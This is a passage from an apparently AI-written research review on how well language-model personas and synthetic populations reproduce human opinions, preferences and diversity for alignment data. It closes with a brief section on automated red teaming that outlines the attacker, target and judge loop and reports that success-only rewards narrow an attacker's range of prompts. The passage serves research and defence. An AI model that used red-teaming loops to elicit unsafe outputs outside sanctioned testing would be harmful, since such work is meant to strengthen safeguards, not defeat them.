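Simulations do best at averages and at the direction of differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that got the direction of group differences right 84.3% of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9% after seeing a few examples, and a statistical model based on demographics scored 76.8%. The system also came close to the real share of people giving each answer on new questions from survey families it had trained on. About 4.5% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real shares, compared with 5.6% for a forecast that gave every group the national figures.

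*Plausible but Not Valid* tested the direction of group differences by changing one detail in a simulated employee's profile. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. Switching gender moved them by only 0.06, and real men and women did not differ significantly.

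Synthetic averages can still differ noticeably from human ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 people's answers to more than 500 questions and had it imitate each person in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average answer of these "digital twins" missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Estimating the human average from a sample of about eight real people would give a typical error of that size, since 1/√8 is 0.35.

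Simulations also reproduce some experimental effects, perhaps partly because the models' training data described them. The digital twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one.

### Personal departures from the average

The digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation between twins' and people's answers to the same question averaged only 0.20. That could mean the model captures little about individuals, or that people answer too inconsistently for anyone to predict.

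Ahn and colleagues separated these explanations by splitting each answer in three steps. Suppose Ana rates a detailed chatbot answer and a funny one from 0 to 100, then rates both again a month later:

1. Subtract the average. People give the detailed answer 50 on average and the funny one 60. Ana gives them 74 and 56, so her departures are +24 and −4.
2. Separate what lasts from noise. A month later Ana gives them 66 and 64, so her departures are +16 and +4. Over the two occasions they average +20 and 0, which is the stable part. The other 4 points in each rating are noise.
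3. Split the stable part. Ana's departures average +10 because she is a generous rater. That leaves +10 for the detailed answer and −10 for the funny one, which are her particular tastes.

Her first rating of the detailed answer is therefore 50 + 10 + 10 + 4 = 74. An average of two ratings still contains some noise, so the researchers instead fitted a statistical model using 49 questions that 2,057 Americans had answered twice.

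Of the 61.2% of variance that was stable, 54.8 percentage points were specific to the person and the question, like Ana's tastes, and 6.4 reflected a person's general tendency to answer high or low. GPT-4.1-mini, which had each person's answers to hundreds of other questions, recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the specific part, so most of what the model missed there was not noise.

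The percentages understate how much this matters for preference data. Ana's generosity adds 10 points to both answers, so it can't affect which one she prefers. The average person prefers the funny answer by 10 points, but Ana's particular tastes make her prefer the detailed one by 10. If raters resemble these survey respondents, models are worst at recovering such tastes, which are the only stable differences from the average person that can change which of two answers a rater prefers.

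The model recovered about a quarter of the specific part on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 questions about other subjects, even though people's answers to those questions were almost as stable. A persona seems to help most when its details are relevant to the question.

Ahn and colleagues also compared four sets of published simulations with a much simpler method, which predicted each person's answer to a question by averaging other people's answers to it. Accuracy is out of 100, but the researchers measured it somewhat differently in each dataset, so scores are comparable only within a row.

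| Dataset and model | Spread relative to people | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average | Variance in departures explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twins in new studies, GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| The survey with repeated questions, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.58 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 40 social science experiments, a fine-tuned model | 0.49 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| 2016 American election survey, GPT-3 | 0.99 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

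In the election survey, the simulated answers varied almost exactly as much as people's, but they predicted individuals' answers less accurately than the average answer did, because much of the simulated variation didn't match the real differences between individuals. This result covers only four questions and an old model. The average was also calculated from real answers to the same questions, which a developer replacing people would not have.

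Widening the spread of a model's answers can make its individual predictions worse, so a developer who checks only the spread can mistake a loss for an improvement. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers, the typical spread rose from 63% to 93% of the human level. But the share of variance the model recovered from tastes specific to a person and question fell from 4.3 percentage points to 1.7.

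Chatbot preference data also show large individual differences. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 using Elo ratings. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since one user casts far fewer votes than the whole site and the two methods gave very different results. The study gives an idea of how much individual variation a synthetic population might have to reproduce, but it did not test whether one could.

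### What 85% accuracy leaves open

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) has the strongest results for simulated individuals. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person.

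The first version of the paper, from 2024, reported a normalised accuracy of 85%, meaning the model matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The current version uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports several baselines. The last column divides each result by people's own consistency of 79.5%.

| Source of the answers | Matches the person's answer | Normalised |
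|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%, so a normalised accuracy of 85% is weaker evidence that a simulation captures individuals than it seems. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency the simulation closes. Simulations based on the interview alone closed half of this gap, and those based on both the interview and survey answers closed two-thirds.

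That is much more knowledge of individuals than Ahn and colleagues' results would suggest. The two studies used different measures, so their results aren't directly comparable, but subject matter may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues' survey covered politics, religion and family, which people are likely to discuss when they talk about their lives. Ahn and colleagues also found that the model did best on political questions.

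Peng and colleagues objected that the data for the first version of Park and colleagues' study were not public and that the interviews might have overlapped with the test questions. In the current version, Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. The other survey answers in the combined version may still be on similar subjects to the answers being predicted.

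Like AI annotators, synthetic populations can score well on average and still miss a minority. Park and colleagues' richer simulations preserved more of the differences between people, closing 57% of the gap in spread between demographic simulations and the real participants. But each simulated person required a two-hour interview with a real one, so the method can't simulate kinds of people nobody has interviewed. It also hasn't yet been shown to predict which chatbot answers the people it simulates would prefer.

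### Coverage of real preferences

*The Persona Fidelity Gap*, an ICML 2026 paper, comes closer to alignment data because it measures preferences. It applied an extended Bradley–Terry model to the reviews of about 268,000 Amazon customers to build a map that puts people with similar tastes close together. Language models then responded to a selection of products as various personas, and the researchers placed those personas on the same map.

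Coverage is the share of real people who have a synthetic person nearby. If d_j is the distance from real person j to the closest synthetic one, and r_j is the distance to that person's k-th closest real neighbour, then

Coverage = (1/N) Σ_j 1[ d_j ≤ r_j ],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose five shoppers have tastes at 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9 on a line, and k is 1. Each has a neighbour one step away, so every r_j is 1. However many personas have tastes at 2, they cover only the first three shoppers, which gives a coverage of 60%.

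Personas built from a real customer's history matched the real distribution much better than invented ones, reducing one measure of distance about 30-fold. But they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of real customers. The personas' tastes were also nearly identical within groups. On a scale where 1 means tastes that point in the same direction, their average similarity was 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 for similar groups of real customers.

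The same personas ranked products well, with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. This is possible because people agree about many comparisons, so even copies of a single shopper could rank those pairs correctly for nearly everyone.

The coverage figures need careful interpretation because even a second sample of real customers wouldn't fully cover the first. A second sample of the same size would cover about 1 − 1/2^k of the first, or 50% when k is 1 and 97% when k is 5, and a smaller sample would cover less. The similarity figures are easier to interpret because they include a direct human comparison.

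Coverage also varies greatly between models. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight language models complete a 44-question personality test as 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies. Compared with the answers of 2,058 people, coverage ranged from 6% to 80%. The researchers deliberately combined attributes in unusual ways, so the personas were not a matched sample of those people, which may explain some of the shortfall. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 raised coverage only slightly, and much more slowly than adding people to a human sample did.

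A simulated population can come close to most real people's answers while varying in far fewer ways than they do. Xiao and colleagues estimated the number of independent ways in which similar people's answers differed, and got 14.4 for the human sample but only 7.3 for the model with 80% coverage. Most answers from the model with 6% coverage lay outside the human range, but they varied in 22.3 ways, so it would have ranked first of the eight models on diversity alone.

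### Links between opinions

A simulation can match the answers to every question separately but combine them in the wrong people. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. They measured how strongly opinions go together by the share of all variation that lies along a single line, the first principal component. If every pair of questions had the same correlation ρ, this share would be

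(1 + 51ρ) / 52,

or 22% when ρ is 0.2 and 61% when ρ is 0.6.

Simulated people's opinions were much more strongly correlated with one another than real people's were. Too much of the variation among simulated people fell along the main dimension of opinion, and weaker patterns independent of it were missing. Controlling for demographics weakened the correlations far more for simulated people than for real ones, which suggests that the models derived many opinions from the demographic traits in the persona.

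When a synthetic population overstates the correlations between people's views, it includes too few people with unexpected combinations of them. Suppose half of a population supports higher taxes and half attends church. If the correlation between the two is 0.2, positive or negative, 40% of people have a combination that goes against it. If the correlation is 0.6, only 20% do, although each question still splits evenly. An assistant trained on the population with the stronger correlation would learn to infer too much about a user's other views from a single answer.

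*Plausible but Not Valid* checked links between answers in more detail, using 68 questions about work that 263 Lithuanian employees had answered. Thirty-seven models answered as 100 of those employees, based on their profiles. The paper scored how closely each simulated sample matched the full human sample in the distribution of answers, the correlations between them, the consistency of each scale and other features.

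| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| The real answers of those 100 people | 0.89 |
| A Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 |
| The best language model | 0.81 |
| The lowest-scoring language model | 0.59 |

A Gaussian copula is a statistical formula that reproduces how often people give each answer and how their answers correlate, without using the wording of the questions. It needs real answers to the questionnaire, which the language models did not have. A developer who already has 163 people's answers would therefore gain little from the best model on this measure, but a developer with no answers couldn't use the copula.

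The models' answers were too coherent, barely distinguishing between related ideas such as doing one's own tasks well and helping colleagues. In the simulated data, 67% of pairs of such ideas were too closely linked to count as separate by a standard test, compared with 33% in the human data. A simple classifier could distinguish the simulated respondents from real ones almost perfectly.

The paper also ran a version of the substitution test. It trained a statistical model on simulated respondents to predict some survey answers from others, then tested the model on real people. The average R², the share of variance explained, was −0.14, which is worse than always predicting the mean, while training on real people gave 0.28. The task was to predict survey answers, but a reward model trained on simulated raters could have the same problem.

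### Groups as the model imagines them

Models often describe members of minorities mainly by their group identity. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their typical day, their values and their hopes. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in the role of 1,512 personas.

People of every racial group mostly used ordinary words such as "people", "work", "like" and "time", while the personas used words that marked them as members of a group. "Heritage" was characteristic of Native American, Asian and Hispanic personas, "resilience" of Black ones, and "abuela" (grandmother) of Hispanic ones. This pattern persisted when the prompt also gave the person's age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

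The prompts named each persona's race, while the questions to people did not, so some extra attention to race is unsurprising. But the prompts named the race of White personas too, and their most characteristic words were neutral ones such as "community", "day" and "work", so the models apparently treated being White as not needing comment.

The distortion was often flattering. On one measure of positive sentiment, Hispanic personas scored 0.81 and Hispanic participants 0.48. Across all groups, the personas' descriptions used more elaborate sentences than people's but varied less in meaning. A developer who checked personas only for insults would miss flattering stereotypes, and an assistant trained with these personas might learn to expect users to talk constantly about their heritage.

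Models represent some groups better than others, even when given real information about individuals. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In alignment data, giving models a "Black" persona made them match Black raters less well, and simulated customers were a poorer match for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

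### Strategies and self-interest

People also differ in how they pursue their interests when these conflict with other people's. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Two cooperators earn 7 points each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 10, and the cooperator earns nothing. Two defectors also earn nothing.

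The researchers tried nine language models and chose the one whose overall cooperation rate was closest to people's. The table shows how often players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

| Network | People | Simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours throughout | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network, same neighbours throughout | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
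| Grid, neighbours change every round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven network, neighbours change every round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Cooperation among the simulated players fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. But the simulated players differed from one another much less than people did in three of the four conditions. The exception was a network where some players had two neighbours and others had up to 16, so differences in position may have produced variation that the model did not. Replacing a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random made some results more human-like, but the simulated players still responded differently from people to what their neighbours had done.

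Synthetic populations may miss free riders, the people who live off others' cooperation. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, had 540 agents from three families of models draw on a shared stock of supplies, then asked how much each would take depending on how much the others took. In each family, between 92% and 100% of the agents adjusted what they took to what the others took. None was a free rider, compared with about 30% of people in human experiments that use this kind of questionnaire.

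This is only suggestive, because a programming choice had removed the dilemma. The game granted every request in full, so agents could not free-ride or harm one another by taking more. The human figure also comes from a different game. Still, some agents had to take enough to stay solvent, and 22% to 32% of those in each family went bankrupt, even though taking more would not have harmed the others. Downes and colleagues think the agents followed the story of a shared resource instead of the actual rules.

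Other models cooperate too little. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason step by step often became free riders in games where players contribute to a common fund. A developer could mix models of both kinds to get cooperators and free riders, but would need human data to know how many of each to include and whether they respond to other players as people do.

In five economic games with real money, simulations that Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys differed from people's choices by an average of 0.29, no better than the 0.27 for simulations given only demographics. People who played again two weeks later differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. These results suggest that a detailed account of someone's life may not be enough to predict whether they will bluff, withhold information or try to exploit an assistant. The evidence is indirect,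 because none of the games involved a chatbot.

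## Why do models narrow human variation, and what restores it?

Synthetic populations can lose most of the variation that developers want from them. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers to the World Values Survey had about 24% of the variance of human answers, and on eight questions every simulated respondent gave the same answer. Anthis and colleagues attribute this sameness to training models first to predict the next word and then to give answers that users like. Two other suspected causes are that the training text comes from an unrepresentative part of the public and that models reduce personas to stereotypes.

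### Training text and typical answers

Anthis and colleagues cite findings that simulated opinions over-represent wealthy, young and politically liberal people in Western countries. The supply of text from different populations seems to matter. Feedbagel's *Scaling LLMs Improves Social Simulation Fidelity in Most Cases* summarises a study of 85 models trained on web text, in which larger models simulated opinions better and improved fastest for populations that English-language websites represent well. An uneven supply of text can explain why simulated opinions lean in one direction, but not why they vary so little, since people who write online disagree widely.

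In principle, next-word prediction trains a model to match the variation in its training text. The penalty for a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If 60% of texts continue with A and 40% with B, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. The output narrows to A if the system always picks the most likely word, or if later training pushes A's probability towards 1.

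*The One-Word Census* (2026) examined when in training models narrow human variation. It compared answers from 105 models in 96 categories, then tested open models at several points in their training. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, already ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, left that figure at 68% for one base model but raised the most common answer's share of the probability from 44% to 58%.

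### Before and after preference training

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested versions of one model from throughout its training. Each version answered World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries, based on a roughly 60-word description of each person's demographics and values. Spread is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real respondents' answers.

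| Stage of training | Spread | Exact matches with the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After tuning on example answers (Tülu 3) | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference training | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6% |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on survey answers | 0.50 | 57.9% |

The spread of answers halved before preference training began. Part of the drop may come from the prompt format, because the base model received plain text and the others received a chat. The base model's answers varied more but were less accurate, missing people's answers by 1.12 points on average, compared with 0.93 after the first round of tuning. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would have matched 52.6% of answers.

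Fine-tuning on survey answers made the model more accurate but further narrowed the range of its answers. The final version kept 70–87% of the human spread in rich Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria. Rewarding a smaller model for matching the distribution of human answers instead cut its spread from 0.73 to 0.21.

There is a mathematical reason to expect preference training to narrow answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when raters disagree, RLHF greatly over-represents the majority's preference. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A to B, and β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model π₀. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best policy satisfies

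π(A)/π(B) = [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

If the starting model gives A and B equally often and 60% of raters prefer A, the tuned model gives A 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% when β is 0.1. A low β also amplifies raters' slight preferences between synonyms, so wording narrows along with opinions.

In Ziaei's comparison, however, preference training slightly widened the spread. The formula applies to answers that raters have compared, which may be why its effect did not appear in survey answers.

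*SimBench* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models matched human answers more closely than base models on questions where people agree, but less closely on questions that divide people. A developer who wants to simulate disagreement may therefore do better with a base model.

### Personas read as stereotypes

*Answering the persona, not the person* tested how strongly a persona determines a model's answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each answered 15 attitude questions as 14,000 real Europeans, given details about each person, including their values. The table divides the variance in the answers into the part the persona explains and the rest, with the total variance for people set to 1.

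| Source | Explained by the persona | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Most of the variation in Gemini's answers came from exaggerated differences between kinds of people, while most human variation was between people with similar profiles. Someone checking only the total spread would have found little wrong, because Gemini's answers varied nearly as much as people's.

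The models relied on a few persona details. Removing the three most influential ones cut the variation explained by the persona by about half. When only the most influential was removed, the next one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. Leaving a stereotyped detail out of a persona may therefore just make the model rely on another.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found more extreme cases. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in simulated answers. Larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. A company using the simulated answers to find the group that felt most strongly about an issue would pick the wrong group at least half the time.

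Anthis and colleagues suggest that preference training could contribute to the narrowing because raters reward answers they like. When a prompt mentions a demographic group, a model may learn to produce what a typical member of that group would want to read. An explicit label may also steer the model towards text about race or gender instead of text by people of that race or gender.

### More randomness does not restore individuals

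Raising the temperature, the simplest way to get more varied answers, did little to vary the answers of Ziaei's fine-tuned models. Going from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the larger model's answers and raised their spread from 0.50 to 0.51. Mixing in predictions from a source without alignment training worked better. It raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on one set of questions, though the spread for Nigeria was still 0.36.

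When randomness does widen the spread, it can make simulated people inconsistent. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, start from the political science finding that most people form opinions issue by issue, and mainly those who follow politics closely hold consistent sets of views. The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to American surveys. But the simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model tested on one survey, was the most extreme on every measure.

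They then tried the usual remedies: raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, and adding a backstory to each persona. To see whether these produced different people or just noise, they measured

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within a person),

where the variance within a person comes from asking that simulated person the same question again. Noise weakens correlations without changing anyone's underlying views. If two opinions correlate at 0.6 and half the variance in each answer becomes noise, the measured correlation falls to 0.3. The simulated public then looks less partisan, but only because its members keep changing their answers.

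With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the remedies reached only 33–59% of the reliability of people who answered the same survey twice, ten days apart. Simulated people switched sides on an issue in 15–18% of cases, compared with 8% for real people. Personas without any remedy already had only 52% of people's reliability, so most of the remedies made an existing weakness worse. With Gemma 4, also open, most remedies kept answers fairly consistent but left unrelated opinions 1.7 to 2.0 times as correlated as people's.

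### Latent-predisposition personas

Bang and colleagues instead tried to make simulated people differ in lasting ways. Their method has four steps:

1. **Give each persona hidden traits.** A random draw decides how closely the persona follows politics (25% closely, 35% somewhat, 40% rarely) and how much it cares about six values, such as tradition and security. Another draw decides how far its view on each issue departs from that of people with similar politics. Those who rarely follow politics depart from it on 81% of issues, those who follow it somewhat on 52%, and those who follow it closely on none. One strong Democrat is noticeably more conservative than similar people on taxes but more liberal on regulating banks.
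2. **Read the answer distribution.** The model gives a probability for each possible answer instead of a single choice.
3. **Sharpen it.** The researchers raise each probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescale the results to add up to one. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become about 97%, 3% and 0.2%, so the persona nearly always repeats its answer.
4. **Calibrate to published totals.** If 60% of the simulated people support a policy but a poll found 50%, one in six supporting answers becomes opposition. The adjustment keeps the personas in the same order, from most to least supportive. Where a poll reports results by party, the researchers adjust each party separately.

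For a fair comparison, the other methods received the same calibration, and every method was adjusted to 90% of human reliability. The table shows how far each method's correlations between answers were from those of real people. The last column shows the error between two samples of real people. Scores are comparable only within a survey.

| Survey and model | Latent predispositions | Best other method | Two human samples |
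|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-day survey, Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Ten-day survey, Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Government spending, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Government spending, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Latent predispositions had the lowest error in all six comparisons, although the lead in the last one could easily be chance. Longer prompts do not explain the gain, since adding hobbies and routines instead of political traits still left an error of 2.10 with Qwen on the ten-day survey. Adjusting the ordinary personas' answers numerically for the hidden traits, without putting those traits in the prompt, recovered most of the gain with Qwen (1.74) but almost none with Gemma (2.46). With Qwen, then, most of the restored variation came from the researchers' random draws rather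 than the model's knowledge of people.

The remaining error is 1.3 to 2.2 times the error between two human samples. The sharpened Gemma personas were also too consistent, changing sides in only 0.4% of cases on the ten-day survey. The method was also tested on GPT-6.1-Sol, whose answer probabilities are hidden. It beat the alternatives there when the researchers had only overall totals, but did worse than one alternative when they had totals by party (2.22 against 1.91).

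Simulated people also overreacted to messages. Reading a news-style story moved real people's views on its topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average. It moved Qwen's ordinary personas by 0.64 and those with latent predispositions by 0.39 to 0.48. If simulated users are this easily swayed, an assistant trained with them may overestimate how much a single argument changes people's views.

The hidden traits are random, so the method can't reproduce any particular person's views. All three surveys were also about American politics, where party divides people more than anything else. To build an equivalent method for raters of chatbot answers, researchers would need to know which lasting differences in taste matter most.

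### Asking for a distribution

A model can describe how a group would answer instead of playing one of its members. Suppose 60% of people with a certain profile support a policy. If 100 personas with that profile each give their most likely answer, all 100 will support it, whereas the average can be 60% if each persona gives the probability of every answer.

Gordon, Petrova and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in the preprint *Do Richer Personas Improve LLM Survey Simulation?*. They work for Prolific, which recruits people for studies and so has a commercial interest in the result. According to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*, they surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer choices, added AI-led interviews, and had models simulate the results.

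When the model simulated all 996 people from their demographics, its error was about three times as large as when it was asked once for the overall distribution, with no information about the participants. Adding interview transcripts to the simulations halved the loss of variance, but the single estimate of the distribution was still more accurate. Asking each simulated person for probabilities instead of one answer cut the error by 35–48%. No method was as accurate as a second sample of real people.

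How well a method did also depended on the measure. The method that was worst at reproducing the distribution of answers was among the best at predicting the most popular one.

Chen and colleagues found the same improvement in aggregate results with four models and two surveys. They measured the gap between simulated and human distributions from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst). On American attitudes, asking the models for probabilities reduced the gap from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. On the World Values Survey, the gap fell from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04 for three models, but the smallest model mostly gave unusable answers.

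The probabilities predicted individuals' answers no better than simple statistics did. For American attitudes, the answers the best model rated most likely were right 58.9% of the time, the same as a baseline that guesses the most common answer among people with similar demographics. A standard regression on those demographics reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, every model did at least 11 percentage points worse than the baseline. Asking for probabilities didn't reliably reduce stereotyping either. On American attitudes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically overstated the share of variation that demographics explain by 8 percentage points when it gave single answers and by 10 when it gave probabilities.

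Predicting a separate distribution for each question can also lose the links between a person's answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used 68 questions about work to compare 47 ordinary language models with 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on a scale instead of text. The decision models came much closer to the real totals when their probabilities were averaged than when each answer was rounded to a single choice. But 33 of the ordinary models reproduced the correlations between answers better than any decision model, perhaps because they wrote all 68 answers in one text, so each answer could depend on the earlier ones.

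### Wider persona sets and the wording of prompts

Developers can change which personas they use instead of how the personas answer, for example by giving more weight to underused ones. When Bang and colleagues reweighted ordinary personas to match human totals, the error in correlations barely changed (1.67 against 1.65 with Qwen). If nearly all the Democrats in a pool follow the party line, there are few exceptions to give more weight to.

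Another option is to search for new personas that together cover a wide range, which *Persona Generators* recommends for stress tests. The search in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* brought personas closer to real customers' behaviour, but it needed real conversations as its target. Without such a target, a search can produce personas whose answers are unlike any human's, as the most varied model's were in Xiao and colleagues' personality test.

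Longer persona descriptions do not reliably replace such a search. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues report that adding detail to personas made models' internal representations of them less varied, an effect they call "persona manifold collapse".

Developers also use personas to write training prompts, and these too can be less varied than they seem. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two sets of instructions written by people with two sets that models wrote using Persona Hub. Repetitive text shrinks more when a computer compresses it. The human-written sets shrank by factors of 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona-based sets by 2.84 and 3.20. The persona-based prompts also contained fewer distinct sequences of words.

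The most repetitive set of prompts came from Tülu 3, the model whose spread halved when it learned from example answers. Nobody has shown that these prompts caused the drop, but they would have exposed the model to a narrower range of requests than human-written prompts would.

Personas made answers to creative-writing prompts somewhat more varied. Less repetitive text compresses less, and DeepSeek-V3's answers compressed by a factor of 2.36 without personas, 2.30 with short ones such as "a PR manager", and 2.27 with ones that added the manager's expertise. The extra detail made no noticeable difference overall. These measures count repeated words and phrases, so they can't show whether the answers express different values.

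### How much human data each remedy needs

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) compares persona methods by how much data from the target survey they can use. The remedies in this section differ in the same way.

| Human data needed | Remedies |
|---|---|
| None | Temperature, diversity instructions, invented backstories, mixing in a less aligned source, asking for a distribution |
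| Published totals | Reweighting, calibration, latent predispositions |
| Interview transcripts | Personas built from what real people said |
| Individual records | Personas built from survey answers, fine-tuning, searches that match real behaviour |

Totals can correct how many people give each answer, but they contain no information about which answers tend to come from the same people. Bang and colleagues supplied this information with a theory of how voters think, based on decades of surveys of individuals. They also used individual answers from one survey to choose their settings, but needed only totals after that.

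Individual records can show which views go together. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people aged 50 and over in France, Germany and Spain, using either seven demographic details or about 175 of each person's survey answers. With demographics alone, the simulated people's opinions clustered near the average, and they gave too few wrong or "don't know" answers to questions about finance. The survey answers reduced both problems, but the simulated people still knew too much and too rarely held extreme views. In a replication of an American study, only the simulated people with survey answers reproduced how financial knowledge, risk tolerance and thinking about the future combine to predict saving.

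The kind of information in a persona matters as well as the amount. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) built personas from a two-hour survey of 124 people and concluded that quality depended more on psychological and social information than on demographic templates or summaries.

Even good records don't help every model. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave nine models each person's earlier survey answers and a structured summary of that person's self-description. Compared with demographics alone, this reduced the error in predicting individuals (on a scale from 0 to 1) by about 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.03 for Claude Opus 5, but appeared to increase it slightly for Mistral Small. For Llama 4 Scout, people's original self-descriptions increased the error,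 while summaries of the same text seemed to reduce it. Fine-tuning on individual records has also had mixed results. In Suh and colleagues' study, it produced simulated users that trained better assistants, but in Peng and colleagues' study, it widened the spread of answers while losing information about individual tastes.

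## Do automated red teams find the failures that varied people find?

Synthetic populations tend to leave out unusual people, and red teaming is where those people matter most. Developers use a red team's work as alignment data in two ways. They keep its successful prompts as tests for later models, and they train the model to prefer a better answer, such as a refusal, over each harmful one.

A tester has to recognise a failure before reporting it. Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, report that Nigerian participants flagged a generated picture of a cat's eye as harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a finding that members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did. Human testers can also identify new kinds of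 harm. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team helps define harms that benchmarks can't measure because nobody has described them yet.

The work can be distressing. At the one site where Rastogi and colleagues paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

### How an automated red team searches

Most automated red teams use the same loop. A language model rewrites example prompts, the target model answers them, and a judge model classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. The system then keeps the prompts that drew unsafe answers, often favoring those that differ from the ones it already has.

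An attacking model rewarded only for success, with no reward for variety, comes to use a narrower range of attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained such a model and measured the average distance in meaning between its prompts for the same harmful behaviour. After 24 updates, the distance in three training runs was only 61–63% of the untrained model's, while success rates against a fixed target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the distance had grown at first, so an early check would have missed the narrowing. A target trained on these prompts would learn to resist a smaller range of attacks.

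### Giving the attacker a persona

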